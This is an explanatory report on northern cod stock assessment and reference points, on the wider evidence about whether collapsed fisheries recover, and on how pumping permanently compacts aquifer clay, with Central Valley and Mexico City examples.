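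A review meeting in October 2023 set the new limit at 40% of B_MSY, the biomass that supports the largest sustainable catch. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), scientists had extended the assessment model back from 1983 to 1954 and added surveys of very young cod. This let them estimate how recruitment depends on the number of spawners, which they needed to calculate B_MSY. The new model put the 2021 stock at 368,000 tonnes, slightly less than the old model had. That was 1.16 times the new limit, so the change in the limit moved the stock out of the Critical Zone without any increase in fish.

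The change had legal consequences. A month later, the Northern Cod Working Group (2023) noted that Canadian law requires a rebuilding plan for certain stocks, including northern cod, when they are at or below their limit. The department had been writing such a plan. The fishing union FFAW-Unifor had pressed for a new limit for several years, according to its *Turning the Tide* (2023).

The table compares the 2026 estimate of 542,000 tonnes with each version of the limit. Most of the limits were calculated by dividing the published stock size by its published ratio to the limit. The Healthy Zone begins at 80% of B_MSY, twice the new limit.

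| Version of the limit | Limit, tonnes | 2026 stock as a multiple of it | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s average, old model | 790,000 | 0.7 | Critical |
| 1980s average, from the 2024 assessment | 587,000 | 0.9 | Critical |
| 40% of B_MSY, first calculation in 2023 | 317,000 | 1.7 | Cautious |
| 40% of B_MSY, 2024 assessment | 276,000 | 1.96 | Cautious |
| 40% of B_MSY, 2025 assessment | 259,000 | 2.1 | Healthy |
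| 40% of B_MSY, 2026 assessment | 238,000 | 2.3 | Healthy |

The two 1980s averages seem to differ partly because the old model began in 1983 and left out three years when the stock was smaller. The old limit was more than twice the new one. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as only "roughly 40% higher", which does not fit the published ratios.

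The old limit was very high for its purpose. In the first calculation, B_MSY, the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, was about 793,000 tonnes, almost the same as the old limit. The old rule therefore classed the stock as seriously harmed until it reached about that size.

Even so, Regular, who leads the assessment, opposed the new definition in a 2025 discussion paper. Regular argued that B_MSY depends too heavily on assumptions, and that changing the years used for the averages shifted it by about a million tonnes. Regular instead recommended a limit based on recruitment, defined as the SSB at which the stock produces half its maximum number of young fish. But that limit would not have been stricter. It works out at about 106,000 tonnes, a fifth of the 2026 stock, on the recruitment curve that Regular and colleagues fitted for the 2024 assessment.

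### A limit that keeps falling

The ratio of the stock to its limit nearly doubled between the first calculation and the 2026 assessment, from 1.16 to 2.28. The estimated stock was only 47% larger, and the rest of the increase came from the limit, which fell by a quarter. Measured against the limit from the 2024 assessment, the 2026 stock would be just short of the Healthy Zone.

The limit falls because scientists recalculate B_MSY each year from averages, going back to 1954, of natural mortality (M), weight at each age, age at maturity and the ages of cod that boats catch. If M rises, fewer cod live long enough to grow large, and the estimated biomass that gives the best yield falls. A stock of the same size then looks healthier because its fish are dying faster. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned about this effect in 2024 and acknowledged in 2026 that the stock's apparent status had tended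 to improve by more than the change in biomass supports.

### What would count as recovered

The department has never set a target for northern cod, so "recovered" has no official meaning for this stock. The Healthy Zone only means the stock is probably above 80% of B_MSY, and the 2026 estimate is about 91%.

Environmental groups want a higher standard. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the goal should be abundance, and that the new label comes more from the changed limit and revised estimates than from additional fish. It quotes Rebecca Schijns, the group's fisheries scientist, as objecting that managers had classed the same amount of cod as critically depleted only a few years earlier. That is correct under the old limit. Oceans North (2026) accepted that the stock was in the Healthy Zone but called its recovery fragile. The group wanted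 growth to last longer before catches rose, and pointed out that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch.

Jake Rice, the department's former chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW in 2025 that the old target was "no longer attainable" because the environment had changed. He was very confident that no management strategy could make the stock much larger under the conditions of the time. Regular told the website that the old limit was considered too high, and that scientists had changed how they interpreted the amount of cod, though the amount itself was the same.

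The criticism of the old limit is convincing, but "unattainable" now looks too strong. The 2026 stock is 92% of the 1980s average in the 2024 assessment. If yearly catches stay at 42,867 tonnes, the department's central projection for 2029 is roughly 590,000 tonnes, which would match that average. The margin of error runs from just below the limit to more than six times the limit. To set the new limit, the review meeting used averages for the whole period since 1954, including the productive decades before the collapse, so a changed environment was not the direct basis for it.

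The old limit was a poor marker of serious harm, but it would be a reasonable target for rebuilding. If the 2026 estimate is right, the stock has nearly recovered by that standard.

### The missing tags

Estimates of how much the stock has grown depend partly on how scientists interpret tag returns. Most tags on cod carry a small reward, which rose from $10 to $25 in 2023, and a fifth carry $100. Scientists treat the $100 tags as fully reported, so a lower return rate for the low-reward tags indicates how many of those go unreported. Regular and colleagues estimate that commercial fishers reported 85% of low-reward tags in 2001 but only 46% in 2019–2023.

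After this correction, the returns indicate the share of the stock that boats caught. If boats catch 20,000 tonnes and the tags indicate that this was 2% of the stock, the estimated stock is a million tonnes. If the tags indicate 4%, the estimate is 500,000 tonnes. Tag returns that are too low therefore make the stock look bigger than it is.

Tag returns did not rise with the recent catches, and each new year of data changed the model's earlier estimates. As an interim remedy in 2026, the department left out the tags since 2020. The table shows how the SSB estimates changed. The middle columns come from the 2024 assessment and from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025).

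| January of | 2024 assessment, tonnes | 2025 assessment, tonnes | 2026 assessment, without recent tags, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462,000 | 541,000 | 284,000 |
| 2023 | 425,000 | 496,000 | 291,000 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 444,000 | 338,000 |
| 2025 | – | 524,000 | 449,000 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542,000 |

In the 2025 assessment, the stock fell and then returned to roughly its 2022 level, but in the 2026 assessment it nearly doubled. The latest estimate for 2026 is almost identical to the earlier estimate for 2022, so someone who trusted both would conclude that the stock had not grown. Leaving out the tags made the recent growth look much steeper, even though the estimates for every year in both assessments went down.

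The low starting point is also based on weak data. The model has no usable autumn survey for 2021 or 2022. In 2023 the survey began two to four weeks early in the northern areas, when more cod than usual were probably still inshore, where the survey doesn't reach. The estimate for January 2024 may therefore be too low. The 2025 survey was also incomplete.

The stock has probably grown, but perhaps by much less than the doubling since 2022 suggests. The two latest assessments show growth of 18% and 33% during 2024. Nobody knows what happened to the tags. Fishers may be keeping more of them, or too few tagged fish may live in the north, where cod seem to be increasing. The surveys could also be inaccurate, for example if more cod now spend the winter in inshore waters that the research vessels don't visit.

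### How the three explanations did

The years since 2016 give a rough test of the three explanations for the cod's long absence.

| Explanation | What it predicted under light fishing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing held the stock down | Fairly steady growth, slowing if catches rose | No lasting growth from 2016 to 2024, then growth while catches doubled |
| The small population held itself down | No recovery from the lowest levels without help | Growth from 10,000 tonnes without restocking |
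| Cod lacked food | Growth when capelin increased, and a stall when they were scarce | A stall with few capelin, then growth with more |

Fishing stayed light throughout, so it cannot explain why the stock stalled and then grew. Light fishing was probably still necessary for the growth, and Rice called it the most important factor in the recovery.

The food explanation fit the evidence best. In both 2024 and 2025, capelin were near their highest level since the collapse. Average M among cod aged five and over fell from 0.39 in 2022 to 0.22 in 2024 and was 0.26 in 2025. The 2025 assessment, which included the tag data, also shows M falling in 2024, but from 0.52 to 0.32.

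The department's failed forecasts also support this view. In 2024 it expected capelin to stay at around 10% of their level before the collapse, and gave a 68% chance that cod would decline within a year even with no catch. In 2025 it expected capelin to fall, and gave a 56% chance that cod would decline by 2026 with no catch. Both times capelin were more abundant than forecast and the cod stock grew, as one would expect if capelin control the growth of cod.

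However, the fall in M is not independent evidence, because the model uses capelin to predict M. In the 2024 version, doubling the capelin available per cod lowers M by about 24%. The condition of the fish is a better check. The starvation index that Regular and colleagues calculate from it peaked around 1998, 2003, 2009 and 2016, and by 2023 it had declined at all ages. But cod are still small for their age. The sea has also been warmer since 2020, with more zooplankton, so the improvement could come from better feeding conditions in general rather than capelin in particular.

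### Why a permanent trap is unlikely

The northern cod stock grew after 1995 from less than 1% of its 1962 size, with no restocking and despite the inshore fishery. If it had a fixed threshold above 10,000 tonnes, it would have kept shrinking.

The stock also showed compensation, producing many young fish for its number of spawners. The estimates of Regular and colleagues work out to roughly 800 recruits per tonne of spawners in 1962, 14,000 in 1995 and 2,000 in 2017. The 1995 figure is very uncertain, but even the low end of the range for recruits and the high end for spawners give more than 5,000 recruits per tonne.

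Regular found no sign of depensation in the stock and no evidence that harp seals were holding it in a predator pit. Regular also cites a 2021 study that found cod genomes had stayed stable through decades of fishing, which suggests that the shift to earlier maturity is not genetic and can reverse.

A weaker form of depensation may still have slowed the recovery. The spawning stock grew by about 10% a year from 1995 to 2005 and by 27% a year from 2005 to 2017. Depensation would make a smaller stock grow more slowly, but fishing and high natural mortality in the early 2000s could have had the same effect.

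Predators could have caused depensation by killing young cod after the recruits were counted, and the mortality of young cod gives a partial test of this. The total mortality rate of one-year-olds was between 0.7 and 0.9 in 2000–2002, when the SSB was around 30,000 tonnes. It was about 0.8 in 2020–2023, when the SSB in the same assessment was above 400,000 tonnes. High mortality at that age evidently did not require a small stock. Mortality was clearly higher only from 1993 to 1995, during and just after the crash.

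Figures for the whole stock could also hide a local trap. Between 2007 and 2009, the biomass of cod wintering in Smith Sound fell below 1,000 tonnes. Regular and colleagues attribute the decline to fish moving elsewhere, including offshore, rather than to deaths. Perhaps the offshore groups could not have recovered without these arrivals. Regular concedes that the lack of evidence for depensation probably means the stock has not yet been small enough to show it.

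### What the next decade could settle

The most useful test would be another drop in capelin while fishing stays light. If food is the main limit, cod should become thinner, M should rise within a year or two, and the stock should stop growing. If the stock kept growing through several years of scarce capelin, the food explanation would need serious revision.

Higher catches will make this test harder to interpret, because a change in growth would be easier to attribute to food if the catch stayed steady. Oceans North, which had asked the department to hold total removals at 42,867 tonnes, expects them to rise by about 55% in the 2026 season. In the department's projections, raising the yearly catch from 42,867 to 64,301 tonnes increases the chance of a decline by 2029 only from 36% to 44%. A single decline would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of fishing. A steep decline while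 capelin were plentiful would be more informative, and would suggest that boats were catching more cod than the records show.

Better tagging could settle how much the stock has grown. More $100 tags, released across the whole range, would help show whether fishers have stopped reporting tags or the surveys are missing fish. Complete autumn surveys at the usual time of year and a proper count of the recreational catch would also help.

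Northern cod probably won't provide much more evidence about depensation unless they collapse again. The cod off Newfoundland's south coast could be a better test, because that stock is still very small. If the water there cools, food improves and fishing stays light, but the stock still doesn't grow, its small size would become the most likely cause.

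## How often closed fisheries stay depleted

Northern cod may not be typical of collapsed fish stocks. Fisheries scientists have argued since 2000 about how often such stocks recover, and much of the disagreement is about whether boats had stopped fishing them.

### The dispute over 90 collapsed stocks

Hutchings (2000), in *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, challenged the common belief that sea fish recover easily from large losses. For each of 90 stocks, Hutchings defined the collapse as the 15 years in which spawning biomass fell by the largest percentage, then checked the biomass 5, 10 and 15 years later. Many stocks of cod, haddock and flatfish had recovered little or not at all.

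*Marine Fish Population Collapses* (Hutchings and Reynolds, 2004) reports that five years after the collapse, 41% of the stocks were still declining and 8% had regained their earlier biomass. After 15 years, 12% had fully recovered, all of them herring or close relatives, and 40% had made essentially no recovery.

Many of these collapsed fisheries stayed open. In 20 of the 56 stocks for which Hutchings and Reynolds had fishing records, boats went on taking at least as large a share of the fish as before. Where fishing fell, stocks returned to an average of 39% of their earlier size, compared with 29% where it did not. Surprisingly, the size of the cut in fishing had no detectable effect on recovery. *Influence of population decline, fishing, and spawner variability* (2001) reports the same result even after allowing for how fast each stock could grow, and suggests that other factors may matter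 considerably more than people had thought.

In 2004, Pamela Mace objected that fishing had continued and that Hutchings's data ended in the early 1990s. She also pointed out that Hutchings had ignored how depleted each stock already was when its decline began, and she listed 31 stocks that had grown after fishing fell substantially. On Georges Bank, off New England, fishing mortality (F) on scallops dropped from 1.74 to 0.09 in about a decade, and their biomass increased 23-fold.

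Mace's list shows that depleted stocks can recover but not how often they do, because Mace chose stocks that had recovered. Mace acknowledged that a much smaller number of stocks, including northern cod, had failed to recover after large cuts in fishing.

Part of the pattern that Hutchings found would also appear in perfectly healthy stocks. Suppose that a stock with a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.2 starts at 80% of its carrying capacity (K) and then collapses. The logistic model gives these results 15 years later:

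| Size of the collapse | Biomass with no fishing, as a share of the pre-collapse level | Biomass with F = 0.1, as a share of the pre-collapse level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 113% | 56% |
| 90% | 79% | 29% |

The stock that lost 90% of its biomass would not count as fully recovered after 15 years, even with no fishing and no other problems. Light fishing would leave it below a third of its old size. Slow growth and continued catches could therefore explain why many of the 90 stocks failed to recover. They explain less convincingly why some stocks did not grow at all after fishing had fallen substantially.

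### Recovery times when fishing falls far enough

Neubauer (2013) and three co-authors, including Hutchings, revisited the question with newer data. Their *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* covers 153 stocks and 184 occasions on which biomass fell below half of B_MSY. They estimated how long each stock took to return to B_MSY. Many had not yet done so, and leaving them out would have made recovery look faster than it is, so they used survival analysis, which treats the time elapsed so far as the minimum recovery time for such a stock.

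In the study on which Hilborn and colleagues based their looser figure of 20 years, recovery usually took less than ten years for a stock with an average growth rate (r = 0.43) and an average history of fishing. This held only if managers quickly cut fishing below F_MSY, the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, and if the stock never fell below a fifth of B_MSY, the biomass that supports that catch.

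Continued fishing made recovery much less predictable. For a stock reduced to 40% of B_MSY, the median predicted recovery time was 5 years with no fishing and 8 years with fishing at F_MSY, but the middle half of the predictions ranged from 3 to 10 years without fishing and from 5 to 27 years with it. Some stocks were likely to recover eventually even at twice F_MSY, which should be impossible in theory. Neubauer and co-authors suggest that these recoveries may depend on the stock adapting or on a run of good years for young fish.

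Deeply depleted stocks and slow-growing species took longer to recover. Delays were pronounced when r was below 0.2, as it is for northern cod (0.17). Atlantic halibut off New England had been at about 1% of B_MSY for roughly a century before rebuilding began, and their recovery could take decades.

Managers had seldom reduced fishing enough to give depleted stocks a fair chance to recover. Of the 62 stocks that were still depleted, only 23% were fished at rates below F_MSY, and only 10% at less than half that rate. This supports Mace's main objection, because most of these stocks provide little evidence about what happens after a real closure.

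Two of the co-authors' universities announced the paper under nearly opposite headlines. Rutgers University emphasized recovery in *Rutgers Study Shows Depleted Fish Stocks Can Come Back from the Brink*, while Dalhousie University stressed doubts about cod in *Don't call it a comeback* (2013). Both readings are fair, because a stock's chance of recovery depends heavily on how far it has fallen. Hutchings told Dalhousie that the findings gave managers a strong reason to cut catches "at the first signs of overfishing".

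In the logistic model, closing a fishery a few years late can delay recovery by much longer. With r at 0.2 and no fishing, a stock at 20% of K reaches half of K in about 7 years, but a stock at 2% needs more than 19. Fishing at F = 0.8 would reduce the stock from 20% to 2% in less than four years. Closing the fishery four years late would therefore add more than 12 years to the recovery, besides the four years lost.

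### What newer studies add

In *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, Keith, Bowlby and colleagues (2026) used assessment data to reconstruct yearly survival and reproduction in 77 fish stocks from the North Atlantic and the northeast Pacific, then simulated their future without fishing. In the simulations, 62 stocks were highly likely to double within 20 years, but the other 15, about a fifth, were not.

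Doubling in 20 years is a weak test of recovery, since it takes growth of only 3.5% a year and would bring a stock at 2% of its former size to just 4%. But the 77 stocks include many that never collapsed, so the figure of a fifth is not a failure rate for closed fisheries.

Keith and colleagues found that a species' biological traits, such as age at maturity and lifespan, predicted stock growth poorly, and that cod stocks in different regions differed markedly. They also found that most stocks had higher growth rates when they were smaller, as compensation predicts. But their method partly guarantees this result. A stock cannot be smaller the year after its lowest recorded year, so its growth rate at that point is never negative.

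Warming may account for some of the regional differences. Mathieu Pélissié and co-authors analysed 315 stocks between 1950 and 2020 and found that productivity had changed abruptly in more than a quarter of them, according to the University of Montpellier's *Detecting declines in fish stocks would help prevent the collapse of fisheries* (2026). More than half of those changes were declines, which were more common where the sea had warmed most. Stocks with an abrupt decline were twice as likely to collapse, on average about 12 years later. If productivity stays low after such a decline, a closure may stop the losses without restoring the stock to its former size.

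Even stocks that rebuild may behave differently afterwards. *Large biomass reduction effect on the relative role of climate* (Durant, Holt and Langangen, 2024) compared 54 stocks before and after a collapse. Higher fishing mortality went with falling biomass in 46 of them before the collapse and in 39 afterwards. The link may have weakened because of better management, since adjusting catches to the size of the stock changes how fishing mortality and biomass are related. The study cannot show how often stocks recover, because it included only those that had regained at least 30% of their largest biomass at some point.

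All these analyses rely on stock assessments, which may be too optimistic. WeAreAquaculture's *Fish stocks are in far worse shape than you think, say scientists* reports a study that counted 85% more collapsed stocks than earlier estimates, defining collapse as biomass below a tenth of the original level. If assessments tend to overestimate recent biomass, as they did for northern cod in the 1980s, some apparent recoveries are partly assessment errors.

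None of this research cleanly measures how often closed fisheries fail to recover. The evidence suggests that most depleted stocks grow when fishing actually falls, but that a substantial minority grow very slowly or not at all.

### When fishing changes the fish

Fishing can cause evolution, according to Hutchings and Reynolds, if it kills some kinds of fish much more often than others and if the traits that make a fish easier to catch are at least partly heritable. Many fisheries probably meet both conditions, because nets keep large fish and let small ones escape. A fish that matures early and stays small is then more likely to breed before a boat catches it.

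Hutchings and Reynolds describe a study of pink salmon by the biologist William Ricker. Average body size fell in 57 of 97 populations between 1951 and 1975, in fisheries that caught about 80% of the adults each year. Ricker calculated that selection could explain the decline if about 30% of the variation in size was heritable, which is plausible. The sea had not obviously changed, and the survivors should have grown larger because fewer fish were competing for food.

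It is less clear whether such evolution slows recovery. Hutchings and Reynolds expected that it would, partly because small females lay fewer and smaller eggs. Neubauer and co-authors found the opposite for moderate overfishing. Stocks fished at about twice F_MSY for more than 50 years recovered faster and more predictably than stocks depleted at the same rate in under 30. One explanation is that earlier breeding raises r. Recovery suffered only after long periods of extreme fishing, at around six times F_MSY, which few stocks in the data had experienced.

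The two findings are compatible, because a stock of small, early-maturing fish may grow quickly in ordinary years but cope badly with a run of poor ones. Neubauer and co-authors warn that such changes could make a stock more variable and less able to withstand bad conditions.

The European Union banned boats from targeting cod in the eastern Baltic Sea in 2019, and the stock has not recovered. Genomic evidence published in 2025 indicates that fishing had selected for slower growth. The deep water where these cod spawn and feed is also short of oxygen, and many of the fish are thin. Poor conditions could stunt the cod even if their genes had not changed, so it is hard to say how much of the damage is inherited. This matters for recovery because thin fish can gain weight within a season once conditions improve, but an inherited change may take many generations to reverse.

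### When other species take over

Other species may also take a depleted species' place in the food web. After sardines collapsed off Namibia in the late 1960s and the 1970s, jellyfish and a small fish called the bearded goby became far more abundant. Jellyfish eat some of the same plankton as sardines and can eat fish eggs and larvae, so they could plausibly keep sardine numbers low.

However, Namibian sardines are a weak example of a collapse that outlasted its cause. Boats kept catching them for decades, and Namibia did not impose a multi-year ban until 2018. Fishing alone could explain much of the delay in recovery, and it may also have given the jellyfish time to become established. To show that the jellyfish are responsible, scientists would need to see the sardine population fail to grow through a long period with almost no catch.

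Red king crab around Kodiak Island in Alaska come closer to that test. Alaska closed the fishery in the early 1980s, and the crab have not recovered in more than 40 years. Too few young crab survive to rebuild the stock. Scientists have blamed earlier overfishing, warmer water and an increase in fish that eat young crab. All three happened at around the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, as with northern cod.

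Grey rockcod near Heard Island, in the Southern Ocean, may face another obstacle to recovery. *Population dynamics and spatial structure of the grey rockcod (Lepidonotothen squamifrons)* describes three linked populations that depend on patches of suitable habitat and on jellyfish-like plankton for food. If fishing destroys one population, the others may lose their supply of young fish, and the stock might never return to its 1970s size, even after several generations without fishing. If this is right, an assessment that treats the rockcod as one well-mixed stock would be too optimistic.

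### Stocks that came back

Norwegian spring-spawning herring had lost well over 95% of their spawners by the early 1970s, a collapse about as deep as that of northern cod. After average fishing mortality (F) fell from 1.65 to 0.12, the stock recovered to an average of 5.9 million tonnes in 1995–2003. Extreme depletion therefore does not always prevent a stock from recovering.

Herring have several advantages over cod. Hutchings and Reynolds point out that they mature earlier and live in open water, where bottom trawls do not damage their habitat. They also swim in schools of their own kind, so boats fishing for other species catch few of them by accident, and a closure is more likely to stop them from being caught. Luck helped too, since much of the Norwegian recovery came from a single large group of fish born in 1983. The recovery still took about two decades, so the stock would probably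 have counted as a failure in a 15-year comparison.

A recovery in total biomass can hide losses within the stock. North Sea herring grew from 48,000 tonnes of spawners in 1977 to 2.2 million in 2003, but the groups that spawn in different places recovered unevenly. *The Once and Future Fish* used ancient and modern DNA to trace the herring's effective population size, a measure of how many breeding fish contribute to genetic diversity, and found that it fell by almost 20% over the past 70 years. Herring from 1979 were more diverse than today's, and the two groups with samples from after the recovery had not regained their earlier effective size. The numbers are still in the millions, so the loss may do little harm.

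Slow growth does not rule out recovery either. Officials declared yelloweye rockfish off the US West Coast rebuilt in October 2025, although they had not expected this slow-growing species to recover until 2084, according to Mongabay's *25 years after disaster declaration major U.S. fishery makes a comeback* (2026). It was the last to recover of ten species that fishing had once reduced to below a quarter of their healthy levels, Saving Seafood (2026) reports. Managers had cut quotas severely, and from 2011 they required an independent observer on every groundfish trawling trip. The cuts evidently worked, but the 59-year error suggests that the forecast badly underestimated either the number of fish left or how fast they could multiply.

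### Canadian cod stocks in 2026

Canada has several cod stocks in neighbouring waters, which allows a comparison of the same species under different conditions. The table gives the latest spawning stock biomass (SSB) as a share of the limit reference point (LRP). The figures for the last two stocks come from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* (2026) and *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026).

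| Stock | SSB as a share of the LRP | Does fishing continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | 228% (2026) | Yes, with a quota of 59,000 tonnes |
| South coast of Newfoundland | 40% (2026, projected) | Yes, at a low rate |
| Southern Gulf of St. Lawrence | About 6% (2023) | Commercial fishery closed since 2009; small catches continue |
| Northern Gulf of St. Lawrence | 30% (2025) | Commercial fishery closed since 2022; other catches continue |
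| Southwestern Nova Scotia and the Bay of Fundy | 24% (2025) | Yes, with a quota of 660 tonnes |

The department sets these limits by different methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Four of the five stocks are far below their limits. Because these neighbouring stocks share much of the same history of heavy fishing and changing ocean conditions, they are weaker evidence that cod rarely recover than five independent stocks would be.

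The two closed fisheries in the table still have some catch. In the northern Gulf, the department allows up to 500 tonnes a year from all sources, and reported landings in 2025–2026 were 84 tonnes. Nobody measures the recreational catch, which is probably a significant part of the total and may inflate the estimates of natural mortality. But ending all catches would apparently help very little. In the 2025 assessment, the spawning stock had a 4% chance of any increase over four years with no catch, and a 1% chance with 1,000 tonnes a year.

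Off southwestern Nova Scotia, fishing has a larger effect. Boats that target cod and similar fish landed 466 tonnes of cod in 2024–2025, while lobster traps have caught an average of 658 tonnes a year. The department doesn't know what share of the trapped cod die, and tested values from 25% to 100%. Ending the cod quota would lower the chance of a decline by 2027 from 68% to 39%, or from 75% to 58%, depending on that share. Natural mortality is still the larger problem for older fish. At an estimated natural mortality rate (M) of 1.24, about 71% of cod aged five and over die each year from causes other than recorded fishing.

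## Aquifers: why the water may return but the storage does not

When people stop pumping from an aquifer, its water level should rise, and in many places it has. Rain refills an aquifer at roughly the same rate whether it is nearly full or badly depleted, so a low water level does not hinder recovery as depensation does in a fish stock. But pumping can also permanently compress the clay in an aquifer, which then stores less water than before even if its water level recovers.

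### How pumping compresses clay

Under river valleys and deltas, an aquifer is usually a stack of sand and gravel layers with clay between them. Wells draw on the sand and gravel, because water moves through them easily. At any depth, the weight of everything above rests partly on the grains of sediment and partly on the water in the pores between them. The part that rests on the grains is the effective stress:

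effective stress = total stress − water pressure

Pumping lowers the water pressure. In a deep aquifer that stays full of water, the total weight overhead hardly changes, so the effective stress on the grains rises by as much as the water pressure falls, as the Groundwater Project's textbook chapter *Effective Intergranular Stress and Soil Parameters* explains. Suppose a clay layer 100 m down bears a total stress of 2,000 kilopascals, with the water and the grains each carrying half. If wells lower the water level by 30 m, the water pressure drops by about 300 kilopascals and the effective stress rises from 1,000 to about 1,300.

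How clay responds when water is pumped out depends on the greatest effective stress it has ever borne, which engineers call the preconsolidation stress. Up to that stress, clay compresses slightly and expands again when the water returns. Beyond it, the grains shift into a tighter arrangement and stay there, which is called inelastic compaction, and the land above sinks. According to the US Geological Survey, or USGS (2007), fine sediments are 20 to more than 100 times more compressible beyond the preconsolidation stress than below it.

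*Preconsolidation stress aquifer systems areas induced land subsidence* (1981) found this threshold in field measurements of sinking land and falling water levels. For each metre that the water fell, the land sank by a small and fairly constant amount, until the total fall reached between 16 and 63 m, depending on the area. After that, each further metre caused more sinking. The paper attributes the threshold mainly to heavier loads in the geological past, which had already compressed the sediment, though slow drainage from the clay may have contributed.

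Under critical depensation, a fish stock below its threshold keeps shrinking, but clay stops compacting once the water pressure inside it has settled. The new low in the water level then becomes the threshold, and the clay loses more storage only if the water falls below it.

### A worked example

The change in a clay layer's thickness is approximately

change in thickness = S × b × Δh

Here b is the thickness of the layer and Δh is the change in water level. S is the specific storage, the fraction by which the layer's thickness changes for each metre of change in water level. It is large for inelastic compaction and small for elastic changes. Soonthornrangsan, Bakker and Vossepoel (2024), in *Linked Data‐Driven, Physics‐Based Modeling of Pumping‐Induced Subsidence*, used this equation and fitted S to measurements. For the two deepest clay layers in their model of Bangkok, S averaged 0.0003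 per metre for inelastic compaction and 0.00001 per metre for elastic changes.

With those values, a 30 m fall in water level compresses a 10 m clay layer by 0.0003 × 10 × 30 = 0.09 m, or 9 cm. If the water level then recovers completely, the layer expands by only 0.00001 × 10 × 30 = 0.003 m, or 3 mm, so 97% of the compaction remains. The example assumes that the clay was at its threshold when pumping began. If the first 16 m of the fall caused no permanent compaction, the permanent loss would be about 4 cm.

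The Wilmington oil field in California is an unusually good test of this arithmetic because its operators restored the pressure. The land above the field sank by as much as 8.8 m before they injected enough water to return the pressure to its original level by 1970. Between 1958 and 1975, the land rose by at most 0.4 to 0.5 m, or about 5% of the sinking, according to *Stress state, subsidence, and faulting in the Wilmington Oil Field, California* (2026). The comparison with aquifers isn't exact, since the oil-bearing sands compacted along with the finer layers.

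Clay also drains slowly, so the compaction lags behind the fall in water level. The response time of a layer that drains from both faces is

response time = (b/2)² × S/K

K measures how easily water moves through the clay. For a 10 m layer with a K of 0.000001 m a day, the response time is 25 × 0.0003/0.000001 = 7,500 days, or about 20 years. By then, roughly 93% of the compaction has happened. The response time grows with the square of the thickness, so a 20 m layer would need about 80 years. Soonthornrangsan and colleagues fitted lower average K values for Bangkok's deep clays, 0.0000002 and 0.0000005 m a day, which would give a 10 m layer response times of about 100 and 40 years.

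This is why land can keep sinking after pumping ends. Five years into the example, the layer has compacted by about 5 cm. If people close the wells then but the water level in the sand stays low, the middle of the clay still has higher pressure than the sand, so the clay keeps draining and compacts by the remaining 4 cm. If the water level rises quickly, most of that 4 cm never happens. The delay gives managers some time to prevent damage, but they have to raise the water level, not just stop its decline.

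### California's Central Valley

The San Joaquin Valley, the southern two-thirds of California's Central Valley, is the best-known case. *Abrupt transition to irreversible damage in the overdrafted Sacramento Valley aquifer system* (Larochelle, Chanard and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveyors recorded up to 9 m of sinking near the town of Mendota between 1925 and 1977. The sinking has continued. Smith, Knight and colleagues used satellite radar to measure up to 85 cm in the southern part of the valley between June 2007 and December 2010, during a drought. They estimated that the compaction permanently removed 336,000 to 606,000 acre-feet (0.4 to 0.7 cubic kilometres) of storage, according to NASA JPL's *Overpumping reduces California's groundwater storage*. That is about one to two times the capacity of the main reservoir that supplies the San Francisco Bay area.

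Land across the San Joaquin Valley sank by an average of nearly an inch (2.5 cm) a year between 2006 and 2022, according to Water News Network's *Groundwater Pumping Drives Rapid Sinking in California, Study Shows*. The Los Angeles Times' *Study finds land sinking at record pace in San Joaquin Valley* (2024) attributes much of the sinking to deep aquifers, where the clay is especially prone to compaction and many farm wells now reach 1,000 feet (300 m) or more.

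The Sacramento Valley, the northern third of California's Central Valley, had seemed much safer. When the state began to regulate groundwater under a 2014 law, it classed many San Joaquin basins as critically overdrafted but none in the Sacramento Valley. Larochelle and colleagues combined satellite measurements of the land with records from about 2,500 wells. From 2016 to 2020, the ground mostly rose and fell with the water level, as it does when changes are elastic. In 2021, during another drought, large areas began to sink without following the water level, in some places by up to 50 cm a year. The ground did not rebound when the water rose at the end of that year.

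Larochelle and colleagues estimated the permanent loss of storage in 2021–2022 at 0.2 cubic kilometres a year, five times the rate of the previous five years. The estimate depends on how well they separated elastic from inelastic sinking. They subtracted the movement that the water levels could explain and treated the rest as permanent. The ground could have risen during the three wet years since, but Larochelle told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, in August 2026 that preliminary observations showed no "huge rebound".

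In theory, managers could avoid this kind of damage by keeping the water above its previous record low, but well records suggest that they would often misjudge where that limit is. Larochelle and colleagues examined 241 wells with records that began before 1980. Of the wells that reached a new low in 2021–2022, 70% were in places with no rapid permanent sinking. Of those that did not reach a new low, 54% were in places that did sink rapidly.

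The likely reason is that a well measures pressure only at the depth where it is open, which is usually in productive sand. Deep inside a clay layer, both the current pressure and the lowest past pressure can be quite different. Well records misled managers here much as trawler catch rates misled the assessors of northern cod, since both came mainly from the richest parts of the resource. Satellites measure the combined movement of all the layers, and Larochelle and colleagues argue that monitoring this movement in real time could have revealed the shift early enough to limit the loss.

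### Mexico City

Mexico City stands on a drained lake bed and has been sinking for more than a century (OPB, *Mexico City is sinking so quickly, it can be seen from space*, 2026). Chaussard and colleagues combined 115 years of measurements on the ground with 24 years from space. They found that the land was sinking by almost 50 cm a year and forecast that it would continue for about 150 years, adding up to 30 m (Eos, *The looming crisis of sinking ground in Mexico City*). That averages 20 cm a year, so the forecast evidently allows for the sinking to slow.

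The clay under Mexico City had already lost 17% of its thickness, and researchers expected the loss to reach 30%. According to IFLScience's *Mexico City is sinking faster than ever*, they wrote that raising the water level could slow the sinking, but that there was "no hope" of recovering most of the lost height or the clay's lost storage.

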